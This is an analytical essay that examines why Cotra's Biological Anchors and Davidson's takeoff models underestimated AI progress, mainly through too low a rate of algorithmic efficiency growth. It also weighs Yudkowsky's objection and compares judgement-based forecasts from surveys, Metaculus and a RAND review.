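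Scaling laws then give the compute needed to train the model, but the estimate depends on how long the model must act before it gets feedback. A model that gets feedback within minutes needs far less compute than one whose feedback takes years. Cotra considered three such delays, along with three quite different ways of estimating the compute needed, and gave each a weight.

| Basis for the estimate | Training compute with 2020 methods, FLOP | Weight |
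|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| What all animals computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, covers the chance that all of these are far too low.

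In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make training affordable. The price of an operation would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, and better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the original median as about 2050.

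Cotra based her halving time for compute mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Her colleague Paul Christiano thought Grace's study of six domains implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's because researchers had been able to aim directly at well-defined tests, whereas they could not measure progress towards a model that had never been trained. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the forecast, and that some readers would reasonably prefer a faster rate.

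### The growth rates, one by one

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework to include AI systems that speed up AI research. The interactive version of his model projected that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compares the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's later estimates. The table adds Cotra's rates, converted from her halving and doubling times.

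| Yearly growth | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson | Later estimates used by Crox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3x | very little | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Efficiency | 1.3x | 1.2x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 2.5x | about 12x |

In February 2026, Alexander drew on Crox's work for Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x, and they expected efficiency to grow 1.3x a year, but it grew 3x. He judges that they were close on spending and hardware prices, didn't account for training runs getting longer, and were badly wrong about efficiency. On a log scale, the efficiency error accounts for log(3/1.3) / log(10.7/3.6) ≈ 77% of their underestimate of effective compute growth.

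That verdict overstates how accurate Davidson's compute forecast was. Crox puts the growth in effective compute in Davidson's model at 2.5x a year, not 3.6x. The model had spending growing 1.9x a year and hardware hardly improving, so its physical compute grew about half as fast as the 4x to 5x a year that Epoch AI measured. On those figures, efficiency explains only about half of Davidson's shortfall.

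Alexander also writes that Davidson's model, with Epoch AI's numbers, puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, in 2030. But according to Crox, the new growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, he also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He admits that this percentage is hard to ground in data.

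Cutting the compute requirement 5,000-fold moves the forecast 9.3 years earlier if effective compute grows 2.5x a year, but only 3.4 years earlier if it grows 12x a year. The effect of correcting one parameter therefore depends on the others, so it is hard to say how many years of the forecast's error came from each.

### How much one rate moves the date

Suppose the best model falls short of some capability by a factor of a million in effective compute, and physical compute grows 4x a year. The time needed to close the gap is:

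- with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, log 10⁶ / (log 4 + (log 2)/2.5) ≈ 8.3 years;
- with efficiency growing 3x a year, log 10⁶ / (log 4 + log 3) ≈ 5.6 years.

The difference between the two forecasts grows with the gap in compute. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so Cotra's central requirement of 10³³ FLOP was ten billion times larger. At the same two growth rates, training compute would close that gap in 13.8 and 9.3 years.

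A mistake about efficiency also has a larger effect on the forecast when compute grows slowly. If physical compute only doubles each year, closing the millionfold gap takes 14.2 years at Cotra's efficiency rate and 7.7 years if efficiency improves 3x a year. Cotra expected compute to grow at less than 2x a year after 2025, so her forecast was especially sensitive to such a mistake.

Readers could have discovered this by experimenting with her spreadsheet, but it was easy to miss. When Alexander changed the assumptions in 2022, the fastest efficiency rate he entered was a halving every 1.5 years, or 1.6x a year. He also slowed the fall in hardware prices, lowered the ceiling on spending and changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much, although some of them had cancelled each other out.

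Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that efficiency would grow faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also objected that her model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for efficiency and hardware prices instead of distributions that change over time. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

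### A missed jump or a wrong average

Cotra's efficiency rate could have looked too low because of a sudden advance after 2020, or because it was wrong from the start. The forecast error would grow differently in each case. If the true rate is 3x a year and the forecast is 1.32x, actual efficiency is 2.3x the forecast after one year, 5.2x after two and 27x after four. If the forecast rate is right but a discovery in the third year raises efficiency 27-fold, the forecast is accurate for two years and then too low by a factor of 27 in every later year.

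The evidence suggests that Cotra's forecast got the average rate of progress wrong. Crox's figure of 3x a year comes from Ho and colleagues' study of 2012 to 2023. Most of those years came before the forecast, and progress showed little sign of speeding up during the period. The figure also leaves out post-training, so it doesn't include the jump from reasoning models. Chinchilla's rule falls within the first five years of the forecast, but removing a 3x gain for it from five years of growth at 3x a year still leaves 2.4x a year.

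A hint of the faster rate appeared in 2020, when Hernandez and Brown reported a 61-fold saving in compute for translation over three years, or 3.9x a year. However, the later of the two models they compared was the Transformer, an unusually good design.

Jumps and averages are also hard to separate in this example, because a smooth fitted trend can hide jumps. The 3x may itself be an average over several. If so, Cotra still underestimated the average, but part of what she underestimated was the contribution of past jumps.

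Her choice of a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's explains only part of the error. Their figure for image classifiers was a halving every 16 months, and she used one every 30 months. On a log scale, that difference accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and 3x a year. The other 70% is the gap between the image-classifier rate and 3x a year, which Alexander attributes to AlexNet being an easy target.

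Because some innovations save more in larger training runs, part of the underestimate of efficiency may also follow from the underestimate of compute.

A forecaster who checked the trend every year would have found the forecast off by 2.3x after one year, about the average error in compute estimates based on test scores. After two or three years, the gap would have been hard to explain as noise. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, but a commenter under Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten points out that she made about five changes to get there, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

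### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks forecasting AGI from trends in compute is hopeless. In his 2021 essay, he argues that the date of AGI depends on the supply of compute, on what people know about building minds, and on how much compute a given state of knowledge requires. Forecasters have a graph only for compute, and he thinks ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the prediction. Krugman's warning about Asia was less exposed to this problem because it rested on limits to the inputs.

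Cotra's defenders could answer that her halving time already covers better knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that if methods improve as slowly as that halving time implies, somebody should be able to match GPT-2 with methods from before 2017 and only about twice its compute, or play professional-level Go with methods from 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He thought both claims absurd. He expected the people who build AGI to take "an algorithmically different approach", and thought a steady halving time couldn't describe that change.

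He was probably right about GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute as a Transformer at 2017 scale, rather than twice as much. That is a reason to reject a halving time of 2.5 years, but a shorter average halving time could still work.

Astral Codex Ten collected several replies to the essay:

- Mark Xu suggested that every method has a range of compute over which adding more helps. Inside an old method's range, a new one might save only about a factor of ten. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped.
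- Carl Shulman argued that researchers usually find new paradigms once they have enough compute to experiment with, so compute deserves the most attention in a forecast.
- Christiano offered figures from chess. With modern software, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less compute than the actual winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold.
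- Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, accepted that a new paradigm might appear but thought Yudkowsky too confident of one by 2040, since deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade.

Christiano himself said that his comparison depends on the target. A 50-fold gain over 20 years of software progress is about 1.2x a year, even slower than Cotra's rate. But old chess programs can't use enough compute to play at the 2015 level, so software looks far more important than hardware when that level is the target. Xu's idea also has a weak point. Vanessa Kosoy, who had asked whether old methods could match new ones with more compute, found it suspicious that a smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different methods.

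In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Biological Anchors the best available method for a "best guess estimate", and he later wrote that it was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. Davidson's framework excludes the case that worried Yudkowsky. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), developers in the framework reach AGI by improving and scaling the current approach, without discovering a new paradigm.

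By February 2026, Alexander thought that the assumption had held up and that compute and efficiency together still described progress fairly well. He regarded reasoning models as a bend in one trend, too small to count as the change Yudkowsky expected. Critics answered that reasoning models were such a change, because capability sped up while OpenAI departed from its usual hundredfold increases in compute. Others replied that reasoning takes much more compute as models think for longer, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

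The size of an efficiency gain affects the forecast date more than how the gain is labelled. A tenfold gain covers one of the ten orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Cotra's central requirement. At growth of 10.7x a year, that brings the date forward by about one year. A method that cut the requirement by a factor of a million would move the date much more. None has appeared in six years, which is weak evidence that none will.

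Yudkowsky got the direction right. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something better. His forecast is hard to score beyond that because he deliberately avoided publishing a probability distribution. No one can score Cotra's median yet either, because it is a quarter of a century away.

After the review, some commenters also suspected that Cotra had chosen her assumptions, perhaps without realising it, to reach a respectable date. Yudkowsky had complained similarly in 2021 that forecasters always seem to put AGI about thirty years away. The pattern is real but loose, since Moravec's date was 22 years away and Cotra's was 32. Cotra had also disclosed the adjustment that caused some of the error. A wrong source and a cautious correction are enough to explain the error in the efficiency estimate.

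### Forecasts made without a compute model

People who forecast by judgement have also moved their dates much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review published in April, compares the main forecasting methods. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060, and in a similar survey in 2023 it was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

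Results on existing tests are a better check on forecasts than later revisions are, because changing a forecast doesn't prove that the old one was wrong, and these questions use different definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark performance suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts using judgement apparently made the same kind of mistake that Cotra made with a model.

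Forecasters can also expect progress too soon. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, compute and efficiency kept growing at their recent rates and AI could do every economic task by the end of 2026. With less than three months left, that looks far too early. The scenario's growth rates were reasonable, so the error is more likely in how much effective compute it assumed full automation would need. Better efficiency data can't answer this part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a forecaster can know how fast effective compute is growing and still not know how much of it a capability needs.

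In their review, Sarma and colleagues criticize trend extrapolation more broadly, because it "assumes continuity" and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Sarma and colleagues accept that compute trends are useful for forecasting, since those trends follow from hardware economics and large investments. They consider efficiency much harder to forecast, especially when companies keep their methods secret. They recommend monitoring that can detect a break in a trend soon after it happens.

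The criticism is correct, but it doesn't explain the largest known error in these forecasts, which is that Cotra and Davidson assumed too low a rate of efficiency improvement. Their assumption that efficiency would improve smoothly may have been right, as far as the records show. The review also notes that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model. A test against language-model data might have exposed the low rate years earlier, though it would not have warned of a breakthrough that hadn't happened yet.
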